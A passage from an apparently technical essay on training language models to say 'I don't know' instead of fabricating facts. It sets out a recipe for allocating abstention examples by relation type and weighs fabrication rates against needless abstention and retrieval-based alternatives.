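2. **Measure fabrication.** Ask about 200 invented subjects for each relation and calculate the fabrication rate under the prompt that users will meet.
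3. **Divide up the abstention examples.** If four relations have rates of 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, a budget of 1,000 examples gives them 450, 300, 150 and 100.
4. **Add known facts from the same relations.** Include some that the model recalls only under certain prompts. PaLM 2 reached 43.6% accuracy after training on such facts, compared with 40.5% after training only on facts it always recalled.
5. **Train, and repeat the first step partway through.** Wei and colleagues tried rewarding abstention on questions that the model had failed before training, and it didn't improve TruthRL. They suggest that such labels go out of date as training changes what the model can answer.
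6. **Test on relations that training left out.** Leave out a relation and its inverse together.

The known facts in step 4 keep the relation itself from becoming a cue to abstain. If the answer to every training question about landmarks were "I don't know", the model could learn to decline them all. Even a balanced set can still cause needless abstention. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes some of it to training examples that look alike to the model but have opposite labels. Questions about one relation are often identical except for the name, so concentrating examples on a few relations could make the problem worse.

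For the test in step 6, the developer should report two rates for each relation: the fabrication rate on invented subjects and the share of known facts that the model now declines to give. If the model could recall 150 facts before training and now declines to give 45 of them, its needless abstention rate is 30%. Overall accuracy can't replace these figures. A model that answers 100 questions about countries, 90 of them correctly, and 50 about fathers, 25 of them correctly, is 77% accurate when it answers. It meets a 75% target even though half its answers about fathers are wrong.

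The examples themselves should match the way models fail on each type of relation:

| Type of relation | Training subjects | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible answers | Invented subjects, and familiar ones whose attribute the model lacks | "I don't know which country Tedoso Hall is in." |
| Several correct answers | Subjects for whom the model knows all, some or none of the items | "Her children include Ruth and Sam. I don't know whether there are others." |
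| Possibly no answer | Subjects who certainly have no object, and others whose status the model doesn't know | "Jane Austen never married", or "I don't know whether he married." |
| Symmetric or inverse | Both people in each fact | The right name both ways if the model can recall it either way, otherwise "I don't know" both ways |
| Composed | Subjects whose first fact the model knows, including exceptions to the rule, and subjects it knows nothing about | "She was born in Lyon, so she is probably French", or "I don't know her nationality." |

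Familiar subjects are important in the first row because training only on invented ones may just teach the model to decline questions about unfamiliar names. The model could then decline to say where Tedoso Hall is but still make up a father for Yehudi Menuhin.

For lists, a developer can apply the scoring rule to each item. If a model considers three possible children 95%, 80% and 40% likely, it should name only the first two at a threshold of 0.75. Leaving out the third should not lower the score as long as the reply doesn't claim to be complete. A grader could distinguish "no such object exists" from "I don't know" by adapting the prompt in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which has separate labels for replies that call a question unanswerable and replies that abstain in some other way.

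Symmetric facts, such as who is married to whom, need care. Suppose a model can name Bob as Alice's husband but can't name Alice as Bob's wife. Training it to say "I don't know" when asked about Bob's wife would teach it to deny knowing a fact it has learned. But training it to answer "Alice" may amount to teaching it a new fact, with the side effects that Gekhman and colleagues measured. It may be safer to train the model to reason through possible answers first.

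For composed relations, the reward for "probably" should depend on whether the premise is true, so that training doesn't encourage invented birthplaces.

### Compared with uniform training and with search

The simplest alternative to targeting is to spread abstention examples evenly. ConfQA spread its examples over well-known and obscure subjects without weighting relations by fabrication rate, and wrong answers still fell to about 5% or less on all four tests. That leaves few errors for a targeted method to remove. But ConfQA also lowered the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points on DBpedia. Targeting would be worthwhile if it kept more of those answers by adding caution only on relations where the model often fabricates.

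But targeting the relations with the highest fabrication rates could make this loss worse. Suppose a developer considers 1,000 questions about which country a landmark is in and 1,000 about who a person's father is. Suppose also that training removes 80% of fabrications but makes the model decline 25% of the questions whose answers it knows.

| | Countries | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model knows | 800 | 300 |
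| Facts it lacks | 200 | 700 |
| Fabrication rate | 75% | 20% |
| Fabrications before training | 150 | 140 |
| Fabrications removed | 120 | 112 |
| Correct answers lost | 200 | 75 |

The fabrication rate is higher for countries, but training loses 1.7 correct answers for each fabrication it removes there, compared with 0.7 for fathers. Lu and colleagues found that models tend to be both more accurate and more prone to fabricate on linear relations, so this conflict may be common. Because the fabrication rate alone is a poor guide to where training helps most, a developer should compare the number of fabrications with the number of known facts at risk, weighting both by how often users ask about them.

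Predicting fabrication from structure is also partly redundant once a relation's fabrication rate has been measured. Testing a relation takes a few hundred questions, and a developer who has done that doesn't need the relation's cardinality to decide how many training examples to give it. Structure is more useful for deciding what the examples should look like, and for relations that nobody has tested.

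An experiment could separate these uses. A developer would train copies of one model on four sets of equal size. The first set would divide examples evenly between relations, the second would allocate them by measured fabrication rates, the third would allocate them by rates predicted from structure, and the fourth would assign the second set's proportions to relations at random. If training on the second set works no better than training on the fourth for unseen relations, any uneven mixture would have worked as well. A separate experiment could fix the number of examples per relation and test whether lists, reversed questions and labeled inferences help more than ordinary questions.

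Search can supply facts a model lacks, whereas training it to abstain can only make it admit that it lacks them. But search alone doesn't always reduce errors. In Wei and colleagues' tests, giving documents to a Llama model that hadn't been trained to abstain raised its correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7% but left wrong ones at about 54%. Documents helped Qwen2.5-7B more, raising correct answers from 22.7% to 38.6% and cutting wrong ones from 61.4% to 46.5%. Adding TruthRL training cut Qwen's wrong answers further, to 14.6%, with 37.6% correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with search still scores better by guessing when the search fails if abstaining earns no credit.

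Instructions to abstain aren't a reliable substitute for training here either. *UniKnow* (2025) covers both recalled facts and supplied documents. In some of its tests, a method that used instructions to abstain was less reliable than a model trained always to answer.

Huang and colleagues combine the two approaches by running a search whenever the model answers "I am unsure." On DBpedia, the trained model gave this answer to 63.3% of questions, although the original model had failed on only 48.0%, so about a quarter of the searches were unnecessary. If the search always found the right answer, the only remaining errors would be the 5.2% of questions that the model answered wrongly without searching. In that case, needless abstention would only delay a correct answer, and a developer could train the model to be more cautious. Careful selection of examples matters more without search, because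 each needless abstention withholds an answer that the model could have given.
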